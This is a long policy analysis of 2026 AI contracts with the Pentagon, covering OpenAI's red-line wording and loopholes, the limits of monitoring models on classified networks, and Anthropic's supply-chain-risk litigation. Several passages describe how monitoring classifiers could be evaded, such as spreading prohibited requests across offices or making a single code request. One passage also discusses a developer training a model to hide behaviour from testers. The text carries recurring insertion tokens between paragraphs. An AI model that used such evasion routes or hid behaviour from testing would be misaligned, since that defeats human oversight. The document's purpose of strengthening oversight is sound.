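Even Anthropic's original terms are unclear. The company's complaint says that its usage policy always contained both restrictions and that the Pentagon had agreed to them. Mowshowitz wrote that the contract itself contained them. Amodei said only that the two uses had "never been included in our contracts". All three accounts could be true if the contract required the Pentagon to follow the usage policy. A ban protects a company better than a list of approved uses that merely omits a use, because the customer can argue that an unlisted use falls under a listed one.

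Anthropic and OpenAI differ most on who interprets the limits. Anthropic wanted prohibitions that would hold even when the Pentagon thought a use was lawful. OpenAI's published terms mostly refer to existing laws and policies, and the Pentagon interprets those. Mowshowitz reports Sam Altman as saying both that it is not up to OpenAI to interpret the law and that OpenAI would refuse an unconstitutional order whatever the Pentagon thought. Refusing such an order would require OpenAI to interpret the law to some extent.

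There is less evidence about Google's terms. The Next Web, citing a single anonymous source, describes them as having no exceptions for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Turner's complaint about "aspirational language" suggests that Google did get some wording on the subject, though not wording it could enforce. Google loses little by giving up a "veto" if that only means it can't stop a particular strike, a power no AI company is known to have asked for. "Control" is broader, and the Pentagon could cite it to object to a filter that blocks a lawful request. Google could still object to an unlawful decision, but it would first have to learn of the decision and then persuade somebody that it was unlawful.

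Almost nothing about xAI's terms is public. Tillipman recounts that Altman told his staff he assumed xAI would tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want", but that was a competitor's guess. In July, Senator Warren (2026) asked Hegseth for the full text of all eight agreements announced on 1 May. She also asked whether they were identical, how they differed from xAI's February deal, and whether OpenAI's terms had changed since 28 February. In September, The Intercept was still waiting for the government to release the other companies' classified agreements. The Google and xAI documents it already had contained nothing like OpenAI's redacted section on "System Oversight", but the unreleased agreements might.

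### Human control where the rules require it

OpenAI's public red line is "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems". The contract wording that OpenAI published is narrower. It bans using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where a law or official policy "requires human control".

Rules that require human control are hard to find. Congress has passed no general one, and Directive 3000.09 requires only "appropriate" human judgment, which is not obviously the same as control. On a more generous reading, "human control" refers loosely to the directive, in which case OpenAI gets only what the directive already provides.

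The word "independently" narrows the clause further. If a model chooses 50 targets and an officer approves the list in a minute, the Pentagon can say that the model directed nothing independently. OpenAI's third red line, on high-stakes automated decisions, has the same weakness. The company's example is social credit scoring, but the contract covers only decisions that already need a human's approval "under the same authorities". If no rule requires a human to approve a score, the clause does not stop a model from assigning it.

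The sentence on testing is firmer. Citing the directive, it requires "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems before deployment. The Pentagon already had to do this, but repeating a legal duty in a contract can be useful. Tillipman explains in Washington Technology that OpenAI generally couldn't go to court over other people's Fourth Amendment rights, but it could complain that the Pentagon had broken a promise to OpenAI. The same would apply to a promise to test. The testing sentence also makes it less likely that the two sides regarded weapons as entirely off limits, because they would then have had no reason to say how to test them.

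### "As appropriate"

Anthropic had turned down wording with a similar weakness. According to Emil Michael, whom Mowshowitz quotes, the Pentagon offered to ensure "appropriate human oversight" and to keep the ability to override or disable the AI system "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers thought "as appropriate" allowed the Pentagon to avoid keeping the promise.

Mowshowitz gives the example that the Pentagon might decide a weapon should have no off switch because an enemy might use the switch. An off switch would then not be "appropriate", and the promise would no longer require one. That might well be a sensible military decision, so the Pentagon could escape its commitment without acting in bad faith. A better clause would have listed the circumstances in which the Pentagon could do without an override and named the official who had to approve it.

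eWeek's *Anthropic Blacklisted, OpenAI Welcomed*, citing Axios, reports that the Pentagon sent a late compromise overnight, with loopholes that would have let it override the safeguards at will. By Mowshowitz's account, which relies partly on private sources, the two sides nevertheless came close. They had probably found acceptable wording on weapons. Anthropic offered for the first time to allow work under FISA, the foreign intelligence surveillance law, and the Pentagon was willing to drop most uses of "as appropriate". But the Pentagon insisted on being able to analyse large amounts of third-party and public data on Americans, and Anthropic would not agree. If this is right, the talks failed over data brokers rather than killer robots.

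### Carson's reading of "surveillance"

Three days after OpenAI signed, it announced that the Pentagon had accepted a limit on the use of commercially available data. The February text had barred only "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". Almost any internal rule would make the monitoring constrained, and officials treat data that anyone can buy as publicly available. OpenAI may not have understood the problem. The Pentagon had been analysing commercial data at scale for years, but The Intercept reports that when someone asked whether the contract would allow this, OpenAI's head of national security, Katrina Mulligan, replied that the Pentagon "has no legal authority to do this".

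Under the March additions, the Pentagon will not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. It also "understands" this limit to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including by buying or using commercially acquired personal information. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026), citing Axios, reported the next day that the two sides had not formally signed the revision. They presumably signed it later, because OpenAI told The Intercept in September that its signed agreement reflected its red lines.

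Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, tried to find a way around the new wording by imagining himself as an "evil" Pentagon general counsel. His argument, which Mowshowitz reproduces, goes like this:

1. The contract refers to FISA, where surveillance has a technical meaning, roughly the use of a device to acquire the contents of someone's communications.
2. An agency that buys location or browsing records intercepts nothing, so running them through a model is only data analysis.
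3. "Tracking" and "monitoring" are not technical terms, but both suggest watching a particular person over time.
4. A single search without a named target is therefore none of the three. Carson's examples include asking who in Tulsa went to the mosque and booked a trip to New York.

He also noted that the contract uses "the Department understands" where a plainer draft would use "this limitation prohibits", and he thought a clever lawyer could exploit the difference.

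The second step is the weakest. The March text specifically includes surveillance through the "use of commercially acquired" information. If analysing purchased data could never count as surveillance, tracking or monitoring, those words would have no effect, and courts generally avoid readings that leave part of a contract without effect. The contract also uses the term "domestic surveillance", which looks like ordinary English, rather than FISA's defined term, "electronic surveillance".

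The fourth step is harder to answer. Suppose a military command buys the records of the port city described earlier and uses a model to profile 5,000 residents near the naval base. If it repeats this every week, it is monitoring them even by Carson's definition. If it profiles them only once, a Pentagon lawyer could say that nobody was watching anyone over time, although the file would still list each resident's religion and debts. The contract would be much stronger if it barred using the model to build profiles of Americans from purchased data, with exceptions for named kinds of investigation.

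The lawyer would only need a reading of the clause good enough to let the work begin, because a court is unlikely ever to see the dispute. Carson still thought the wording was an improvement if the Pentagon applied it in good faith, since it went beyond what the law requires. But he told The Intercept that it was "no guardrail at all". He co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, which is a reason to check his argument but doesn't make it wrong.

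The word "intentionally" leaves another loophole. An analyst who asks a model to map a foreign suspect's contacts will get Americans in the answer without looking for them. A former Pentagon official who worked on military AI called the word a "get out of jail free card". Some qualifier of this kind is reasonable, because a ban on any output that mentions an American would rule out most intelligence work. Tillipman suggests either defining domestic surveillance to include predictable by-products or setting rules for what happens to them. The contract could, for example, require analysts to delete Americans' names unless a supervisor approved keeping them.

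OpenAI also says the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, will not use the service without a new agreement. This would stop the Defense Intelligence Agency from running the port city project with ChatGPT, but it would not stop a combatant command or a special operations unit. OpenAI listed the assurance separately from the new contract language, and Carson told The Intercept that he didn't believe it was in the contract. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, said OpenAI could settle doubts about the contract only by releasing the text. He thought it possible that OpenAI knew its red lines were empty, or that it and the Pentagon understood the contract differently.

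It is unclear why the Pentagon agreed to language on purchased data in OpenAI's contract days after it reportedly refused to give up such data for Anthropic. It may have wanted a quick deal, or it may interpret the language much as Carson feared. Tillipman's explanation is that the structure of OpenAI's contract leaves interpretation to the government and removes the risk that a vendor will switch off the model during an operation. Warren asked Hegseth whether any company had received narrower terms than Anthropic.

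### Does the contract freeze today's law?

Many of OpenAI's limits refer to existing rules, so the Pentagon could loosen some of them by rewriting its own policies. OpenAI says the contract prevents this because it refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", and use of its models must meet today's standards even if the rules change. That would be a real concession by the Pentagon, which would be bound by limits that the law might no longer contain.

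The published wording gives the claim little support. Only Directive 3000.09 has a version date, 25 January 2023, and that date is in the sentence about testing. The sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" without a date, which could mean whatever policy is in force when someone uses the model. The years in "National Security Act of 1947" and "FISA Act of 1978" are parts of the laws' names. If they fixed the version, the contract would refer to a version of FISA without Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, and neither side can have intended that.

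To freeze a rule, a lawyer would normally write that it applies "as in effect on" a certain date. Tillipman points out that the unpublished part of the contract may include such a phrase, so OpenAI could still be right that the contract freezes the rules. Almost all the legal opinions Mowshowitz saw rejected that claim. He thought it was arguable for the directive, but considered the directive a small obstacle anyway.

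The question became more pressing in June, when President Trump ordered a new version of the directive. If the new version requires less testing, OpenAI can argue that its contract still demands the 2023 standard. That argument would be much harder to make about human control. Even if the contract fully locked in today's law, it would keep the law's gaps as well as its protections.

### What a company can do after a breach

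OpenAI said that if the government violated the contract, "as with any contract, we could terminate it". A Council on Foreign Relations commentary expressed disbelief at this answer and called it an "enforcement paradox". The answer also leaves out how government contracts usually work. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchases, the government can end a contract for its own convenience and order changes to the work. A contractor that thinks the government has broken the agreement typically has to keep working and file a claim under the Contract Disputes Act. According to Tillipman, the usual remedy is money, which may take months or years to obtain.

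That system makes sense for a company building a bridge, which wants to be paid and can be compensated later. It works very badly for an AI company that has ruled out certain uses of its model, because the company would have to keep supplying the model for a use it objects to, with only the possibility of compensation later.

OpenAI may have better terms, because the Pentagon's award notice, reproduced by HigherGov, describes its 2025 deal as a prototype "other transaction agreement", a kind of deal for research and prototypes. The Federal Acquisition Regulation and the Contract Disputes Act don't apply to these agreements, so the parties write their own rules on disputes and termination. OpenAI may or may not have negotiated a right to leave after a breach. The full terms would show whether it has to give notice first, whether the Pentagon gets time to fix the breach, and who settles disagreements.

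In March Tillipman could not tell which kind of agreement covered OpenAI's classified work. Judging by documents released since then, it is probably an other transaction agreement like the earlier deal, because The Intercept describes the 27 February text as the latest version of that deal. The award notice shows that the Pentagon initially committed just under $2 million of the possible $200 million. By leaving early, OpenAI would have risked little money under the contract itself, but far more in future government business.

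A company whose model reaches the military through a partner has a further difficulty, because each agreement involved can have different limits and remedies. Anthropic's right to cut off a use of Claude on Palantir's platform, for example, may depend on its commercial agreement with Palantir, which has its own contract with the Pentagon.

Even a clear right to terminate is a clumsy remedy. The company can act only after it discovers misuse that has already happened, and it must then withdraw the model from everyone, including people using it to plan deliveries. The government may also block the withdrawal. According to Tillipman, The Washington Post reported that the administration would use "government powers" to keep Claude running until it had a replacement. A right to suspend one disputed use while cleared officials from both sides reviewed it would be far more practical, but nothing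 OpenAI has published includes one.

The contract may be more useful as a basis for technical limits. A general permission for all lawful purposes makes it doubtful whether OpenAI may block a lawful request. The March additions help because the Pentagon no longer has a right to uses that break them. OpenAI can point to them if it builds a classifier to stop the profiling of Americans. But Altman told staff he hoped that good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them", which did not sound as if he was relying on a contractual right. He also told them that they "do not get to make operational decisions".

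OpenAI's March update mentions one forum where the companies might resolve such questions. The Pentagon planned to convene a working group of leaders from the AI companies, cloud providers, and its own policy and operational staff to discuss new AI capabilities, privacy and national security. OpenAI said it would take part, but did not say that the group could interpret a contract, investigate a complaint or publish anything. Its description of the membership does not include Congress, civil liberties groups or independent researchers.

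The working group could still be useful if it agreed on what "tracking" and "monitoring" mean. It might also ease a problem from the February negotiations. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI believed antitrust law prevented it from consulting Anthropic about terms, so the two companies never discussed them with each other, while the Pentagon knew what it had offered both. In the working group, the companies could at least discuss common definitions, though the Pentagon, their customer, would be present.

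## Checking how the model is used after deployment

An AI company can object to a breach of its contract only if it finds out about the breach. When customers use its ordinary commercial service, most of the evidence is on the company's own servers. On a military network, the customer or another contractor usually has the evidence, so the AI company depends on what they choose to tell it.

### What the company can see

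| Arrangement | Example | What the AI company can see | Who holds the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cloud the company runs | Commercial Claude or ChatGPT | Requests, answers, accounts and volumes | The company, unless it has agreed not to keep them |
| A partner's platform on a classified network | Claude Gov through Palantir | Nothing directly | The partner or the Pentagon |
| A system the customer controls | A retrained copy of gpt-oss-20b | Nothing | The customer |

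Suppose the defence agency in the port city example asks a model to profile 5,000 residents. If the agency uses a commercial service, the requests reach the AI company's servers under the agency's account. Classifiers can flag them as they arrive, and staff can look at the account's other requests. But large customers often negotiate "zero data retention", under which the company deletes requests and answers once it has processed them. A classifier can still block individual requests, but staff can't look back over a month of them for patterns.

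If the agency uses Claude Gov through Palantir, the requests never reach Anthropic. Palantir or the Pentagon may have a complete record, but Anthropic would have to ask for it. Anthropic's reported query about Claude's part in the Venezuela raid is consistent with this, because the company would not have needed to ask if it could have looked up the answer. The developer of an open model may not even know that a military is using it.

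### OpenAI's claim and Anthropic's

As OpenAI describes it, its arrangement for the classified networks is closer to the first row of the table. The day after it signed, it wrote that the design of the deployment "will enable us to independently verify that these red lines are not crossed", including by running and updating its own classifiers. Anthropic, however, told the appeals court in April that it cannot monitor Claude on a partner's platform and has no "direct visibility into how the model is being used".

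Both statements could be true, because OpenAI says it runs the safeguards itself, while Anthropic's model went to a partner. But the evidence for Anthropic's statement is much better. OpenAI was describing a system it had not yet deployed, to a public that was worried about the deal. In its announcement, OpenAI didn't explain where requests are stored or for how long, whether flags can leave the classified network, or who may act on them.

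Anthropic was addressing a court, and the Pentagon had a strong incentive to prove it wrong. Emil Michael tried to, in a declaration listing ways Anthropic could still affect its models after delivery. Anthropic replied that it has no back door or remote off switch. The Pentagon grants access to any cleared Anthropic engineers who work on a deployed model and supervises their work. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, largely accepted this. According to The Washington Times (2026), she found that Anthropic has no technological way to enforce its terms on the Pentagon, and MeriTalk reports that she rejected the government's argument about backdoor access. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon in September, but the summary of its reasons discusses the restrictions trained into Claude and a dispute over what the contract allowed, rather than remote access.

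That makes the court filing still stronger evidence than Mowshowitz's account, in which Anthropic's classifiers and engineers could monitor classified use. He did not know whether the contract guaranteed this access or the Pentagon allowed it. The filing suggests he might still be partly right, since an engineer working with the Pentagon's permission may see a good deal but may not be free to tell Anthropic what she saw.

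Claude's trained refusals still apply on the classified network. The appeals court noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. However, no report is sent automatically when Claude refuses. The user sees the refusal and may rephrase the request or try another model, and Anthropic hears about it only if somebody complains.

Even if OpenAI's system works exactly as described, OpenAI could reasonably claim to detect some breaches, but not to "verify" that there were none. A classifier can analyse a request to sort 5,000 phones by their overnight location, but it can't determine whether the agency bought the records, what an officer will do with the result, or whether the phones belong to Americans, unless the data shows this. To check these things, OpenAI would need to follow the work outside the model, and nothing it has published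 gives it the right to do so.

The Pentagon also has a respectable reason to keep AI companies out. A company that could read every request would know which targets interest a commander and when activity is rising, and so would a spy inside the company. The supply-chain law that the Pentagon used against Anthropic covers the risk that someone might "surveil" a system as well as disrupt it. *I want the deal that the US government got*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that nobody can sabotage a system they can't access, so the government had little to fear from Anthropic. That is mostly right about sabotage after delivery, but without access the company also can't check how the Pentagon uses the model.

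### One prohibited request in ten thousand

Suppose OpenAI, or whoever runs the safeguards, can see everything on a classified network. The network handles 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 belong to a prohibited programme. A classifier catches 95% of the prohibited requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. These numbers are invented, but that accuracy would be good for a category as vague as mass surveillance.

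The classifier correctly flags 95 requests and wrongly flags 9,999, so about one flag in 106 is real. If each reviewer can check 200 flags a day, or one every two and a half minutes, the company needs 51 reviewers. All of them would need clearances, and many would also need permission to see particular programmes. They would spend nearly all their time reading innocent requests, and people tend to stop paying attention when doing such work.

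A second, slower model could screen the flags before people read them. If it kept 95% of the real flags and dismissed 98% of the false ones, about 90 real flags and 200 false ones would remain, and two people could read them all. But this works only if the second model doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. If both misclassify a prohibited request because it looks like a payroll check, adding the second model doesn't help catch it.

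Counting flags by office may be more useful than judging each flag. Suppose the million requests come from 1,000 offices that each send 1,000 a day.

| Office | Prohibited requests | Flags expected in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent | 0 | 10 |
| Runs the whole programme of 100 requests | 100 | 104 |
| Runs a larger programme | 500 | 480 |
| Runs the larger programme, but the classifier catches only 2% of it | 500 | 15 |

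The number of flags from an innocent office will vary around ten a day, but chance alone will very rarely take it above 25. An office with 104 or 480 flags therefore clearly stands out. Reviewers can see this without reading any requests, though someone would then have to find out why that office is different.

This supports Boaz Barak's argument in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* that mass surveillance is harder to hide than a single misuse, so the safeguards against it don't need to be perfect.

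One reader who replied to him was less worried about users tricking the model than about surveillance that is "simply indistinguishable from innocuous use". Each request might be ordinary data analysis, and only the requests taken together would be objectionable. The reader thought large-scale patterns might still reveal such a programme, but that it would be a big stretch to be even 50% confident that OpenAI could prevent it if the Pentagon acted in bad faith.

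The last row of the table shows why this objection is serious. If the classifier catches only 2% of the prohibited requests, the guilty office gets about 15 flags. On any given day, about 80 of the innocent offices would get at least as many by chance. An analyst would have no good reason to suspect the guilty office more than those 80.

Keeping records would help a great deal. Over 30 days, the guilty office would collect about 450 flags and an innocent one about 300, a difference much too large to be luck. If the system deletes each day's results, nobody can add them up. Other critics of Barak's essay raised the same problem because they expected the classified service to have zero data retention. Barak answered that OpenAI already deals with such difficulties in biology and cyber. That is true, but a company that keeps no record of biology requests can at least recognise a dangerous one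 when it arrives. Records also help only if the classifier flags prohibited requests more often than innocent ones.

A prohibited programme can also stay under the threshold in other ways, some of which don't require deliberate evasion. If it spread 100 requests a day across 100 offices, it would add about one flag a day to each. A counterintelligence office whose lawful work involves profiling people may get hundreds of flags every day, so reviewers would have to compare its flags with its own past record. That comparison fails if the prohibited programme was already running when the records began. If every military user reaches the model through one shared account on a partner's platform, the company can't count flags by office.

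The most awkward case for Barak is an analyst who asks the model once for a program that scores all 5,000 residents, then runs it every week without using the model again. This would be mass surveillance, but OpenAI would see only one request for fairly ordinary code. It would do better to watch for such requests than to rely on the volume of requests.

Barak acknowledges that classified work makes abuse harder to detect, and that the public might never have heard of the NSA's overreach if Edward Snowden, a contractor, had not leaked its files in 2013. He also argues that AI can scale up oversight as well as surveillance. A model on the classified network could read every request in context, which no team of 51 people could do, but somebody would still have to be free to report what it found.

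### Microsoft and Unit 8200

The best-documented case of a technology company investigating a military customer is Microsoft's investigation of its Israeli military customer. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, had been storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Sources in the unit said the recordings had helped prepare air strikes.

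Microsoft had already reviewed its work for the Israeli military, and said in May 2025 that it had found no evidence that the military had used Azure or Microsoft's AI products to target or harm people in Gaza. It also said that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers and devices. After The Guardian's report, it hired the law firm Covington & Burling to do another review.

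The investigators examined Microsoft's own business records, including accounts, internal documents, emails and messages. They did not open the recordings, because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy. On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told staff that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. Microsoft cut off some of the ministry's subscriptions, including certain storage and AI services, but kept supplying other services, such as cybersecurity.

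This is partly encouraging because Microsoft confirmed much of what it needed to know without reading the customer's data. It used records of what the customer had bought and what Microsoft's own staff had written about it. An AI company could learn something similar from counts of requests. Microsoft also stopped particular services without withdrawing everything.

But The Guardian, not Microsoft, detected the problem, with help from people inside the unit and the company. Smith thanked the newspaper for information that Microsoft could not obtain. According to The Guardian, the unit had been using the system since 2022. Its sources said the unit moved the data elsewhere within days of the first article, weeks before Microsoft cut off any services.

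Microsoft also had better conditions for investigating than an AI company is likely to have at the Pentagon. Microsoft ran the data centres, its terms banned mass surveillance of civilians, and the storage was on a commercial service in Europe. On an American classified network, employees who knew about a similar project could go to prison for describing it to a reporter, and investigators might need the customer's permission to read their own company's emails about it.

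### Who else could find out

Several people outside the AI company could examine how the military uses a model, but few of them are well placed to discover a breach that nobody has told them about.

| Check | Could it detect a breach? | Could it confirm one? |
|---|---|---|
| Audit logs | Yes, if somebody independent searches them | Yes |
| Inspectors general | Sometimes, in a planned audit | Yes |
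| Congress and its auditors | Occasionally, by asking the right question | Yes, if officials hand over the records |
| Freedom-of-information suits | Rarely | Partly, from contracts and policies |
| Outside evaluators with clearances | Yes, if they can read the logs | Yes |

A useful audit log would record who made each request, what data the model retrieved, what it output and, for an agent, what actions it took. Auditing similar records has exposed some misuse at the NSA. In 2013 the agency's inspector general, George Ellard, told Senator Charles Grassley about 12 cases since 2003 in which staff had deliberately misused its surveillance systems. In one case, a member of the military looked up six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend on his first day with access, and an audit of the searches uncovered this within four days. In another, an employee listened to the calls of several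 foreign women over about five years, and the agency found out because one of the women became suspicious and told someone.

These people were breaking the agency's rules, and the agency wanted to catch them. But if senior officials have decided that profiling the port city is lawful, an auditor who works for them will see thousands of authorised searches and take no action. The log would be full of evidence that the programme breaks OpenAI's contract, though the auditor may never have read that contract. Independent access to the logs is therefore more important than how detailed they are.

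An inspector general can read classified files and question staff, and so can confirm a complaint much better than a court or a journalist can. The inspector general could also detect breaches by choosing a few military offices each year and comparing their requests to the model with the contract's limits. That would require technical staff and a defence secretary willing to let the investigation go ahead. The inspector general would also need to treat breaches of contract as part of the job, even when they break no law.

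Congress can make the Pentagon answer questions that nobody else can. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency disclosed that it bought phone-location data after Senator Ron Wyden's staff asked about it. The inquiry uncovered the practice, but it depended on a senator who already suspected it and knew how to describe it. Secret briefings also don't ensure that anyone objects. The intelligence committees had known about the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records for years before Snowden told the public.

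The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how well the Pentagon oversees its own AI in *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. The report says the department had counted 378 uses of AI by February. The Pentagon's AI office writes the guidance on responsible use, and the armed services and defence agencies carry it out. The office is also responsible for checking the department's AI. Since August 2025 it has been under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who is in charge of getting more AI into use. It previously reported to the deputy secretary of defence.

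The Pentagon office that has overseen responsible AI use since 2022 had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). If three people split 378 uses evenly, each would have 126 to follow.

GAO also surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. Some of the projects were weapons, including systems for recognising targets and seeing through camouflage (Eisner, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). In three of the ten cases, respondents were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's outputs. In four, respondents said that none of the project's requirements matched the department's principles for responsible AI (EconoTimes, *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*,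 2026).

Ten projects can't represent all 378, and most of them probably didn't involve Claude or ChatGPT. A project may also be monitored even if the people the Pentagon made responsible for it are unsure. But if they don't know whether anyone is watching its outputs, an AI company shouldn't assume that someone is. GAO's recommendations were modest for a policy that dates from 2020. It said the AI office should address its staffing needs and settle who does what in the forum where officials discuss such problems, and how often the forum should meet.

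Freedom-of-information suits mostly reveal what the two sides promised. Even the contracts that The Intercept obtained don't show who monitors OpenAI's model, though the blacked-out section on "System Oversight" might. A judge is very unlikely to order the release of request logs from a classified network, because the law exempts properly classified records. A suit could still help confirm a breach if, for example, it produced an unclassified purchase order for location data from an office that also used ChatGPT.

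Outside evaluators with clearances could do much more, although there is no public evidence that any have examined how the military uses a frontier model. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report is a partial precedent, since Anthropic let the reviewers see material it withheld from the public. For a military deployment, the Pentagon would have to grant access. The evaluators would need the logs, the full contract, and the right to report problems to both the company and Congress. If the Pentagon could choose them, pay them and cancel their clearances, they would be little more independent than its own staff.

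Britain has something close to this for its intelligence agencies. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, has inspectors who can enter the agencies and examine their records. The agencies generally need a warrant approved by one of the commissioner's judges to keep a large dataset mostly about people of no intelligence interest. The port city records would probably count as such a dataset. But inspectors miss things too. In 2019 MI5, the domestic security service, admitted to the commissioner that it had been keeping some intercepted material without the required safeguards. People inside MI5 had known about the problem for years.

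An easier step would be for the Pentagon to send OpenAI a monthly count of requests and flags for each office on the classified network, with code numbers in place of names and none of the text. OpenAI could then ask cleared reviewers to look at office 417, but would not learn what that office does until given permission. The Pentagon might object that a sudden rise in requests could reveal a coming operation, but it could delay the counts by three months. They would then arrive too late to stop a strike but soon enough to catch a surveillance programme that runs every week.

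## What happened when a company refused the government's terms

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's "all lawful purposes" clause on 26 February 2026, kept to its decision and lost the Pentagon's business. It has been in court over the consequences since March. The case is the best test so far of whether an AI company can keep to a safety judgement that a government customer rejects. Nobody disputes that the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else. The courts have had to decide whether the government could also penalise the company, and so far they disagree.

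### Two refusals

From early December to early March, Dario Amodei and Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language. In her August ruling for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Rita Lin described these private talks as respectful throughout, regardless of what the two sides were telling the press.

Amodei refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare because Claude could not yet do it reliably and mistakes would have grave consequences. He objected to mass surveillance mainly because, he wrote, "AI fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans" and existing law did not deal with the change. He also had a technical worry that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

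In a 15 January email, Amodei said the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that the company was not second-guessing the Pentagon's operational expertise. This explanation fits the weapons refusal well, because Anthropic knows more than military commanders about how Claude fails and could drop that refusal once the model improves. It fits the surveillance refusal less well, because that refusal is mostly a judgement about what the law ought to say, and a more capable model would make the problem worse.

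Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided that Anthropic was the wrong one.

### The question about the Venezuela raid

In January 2026 American forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. The press reported that Claude had been used in the raid and that someone at Anthropic had asked about it afterwards. The court papers probably describe the same exchange, but they do not name the operation.

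In a memo of 2 March, Michael wrote that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of Claude "during a time of active military operations", although the company's contract with the main contractor clearly permitted it. He later said he was referring to a comment an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a software vendor. Anthropic says it did not object to the use. Amodei told the Pentagon so before it acted against the company, and the government does not dispute this.

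Lin noted that the record does not show what concerned the executive, who might have doubted that Claude was capable of the task or that the operation was legal or moral. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, described something more serious, a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an ongoing overseas operation (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

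Amodei's assurance makes Lin's version more convincing, though an officer who heard about the question second-hand might reasonably have wondered whether Anthropic would try to withdraw the software. Even so, the episode sets a bad precedent for oversight. Asking a partner was one of Anthropic's few ways to find out how the military used Claude, and the Pentagon then listed the question among its reasons for treating the company as a threat. Reviewers at other companies may decide it is safer not to ask how the military uses their models.

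### The deadline

On 24 February Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, met Pete Hegseth. By Heck's account, which the government does not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and did not say the model was unsafe or insecure. But he said the Pentagon had plenty of other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and that none of them would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses.

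Hegseth described two things that might happen if Anthropic refused. The Pentagon could designate the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the whole government, or it could use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that the government can't do without it. Neither allowed for the usual result of a failed negotiation, in which the two sides simply stop doing business.

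Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. President Trump posted his order to federal agencies at 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline. He allowed a six-month phase-out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help with it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred a company that sells boots to the Army from using Claude to write its advertisements.

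### Two designations under two laws

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws with similar purposes but different wording.

| | The 2010 law (Section 3252) | The 2018 law (Section 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
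| Which systems it covers | National security systems | Information technology more broadly |
| Which court hears a challenge | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit |
| Result so far | Lin ruled the designation unlawful on 27 August | The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation on 25 September |

A company has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit to challenge an exclusion under the 2018 law (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic therefore had to bring two cases, and it filed both on 9 March. As a result, the dispute has produced two rulings that are hard to reconcile.

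### Judge Lin's rulings

On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction that temporarily blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under the 2010 law. The injunction restored the position before Trump's post, but it did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully moving to other suppliers. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims, but rejected its argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

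The government's technical case had mostly failed by then. Its only analysis was a four-page memo that Michael wrote three days after Hegseth announced the result. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Once it was clear that Anthropic had no access to the deployed model, the government argued instead that the company might secretly "poison" a future version before delivering it.

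Lin replied that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version of Claude on prompts resembling real work, and that the Pentagon decides whether to install it. The government offered no evidence that these tests would miss tampering. Lin may have trusted the tests a little too much, because a developer who wanted to hide a behaviour could train the model to show it only in rare circumstances that testers might never create. But OpenAI or Google could do the same, and the government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's only remaining argument was that Anthropic, unlike the other developers, could not be trusted.

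Lin found no good basis for that claim. She wrote that the 2010 law is about adversaries who act covertly, whereas Anthropic had argued openly for a contract term. If insisting on terms or asking awkward questions made a supplier a potential saboteur, the Pentagon could apply the label to almost any supplier it found difficult.

The Pentagon had also skipped some of the law's safeguards. Hegseth had to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but his letters to the committees did not explain this. The Pentagon's own regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with the company being assessed.

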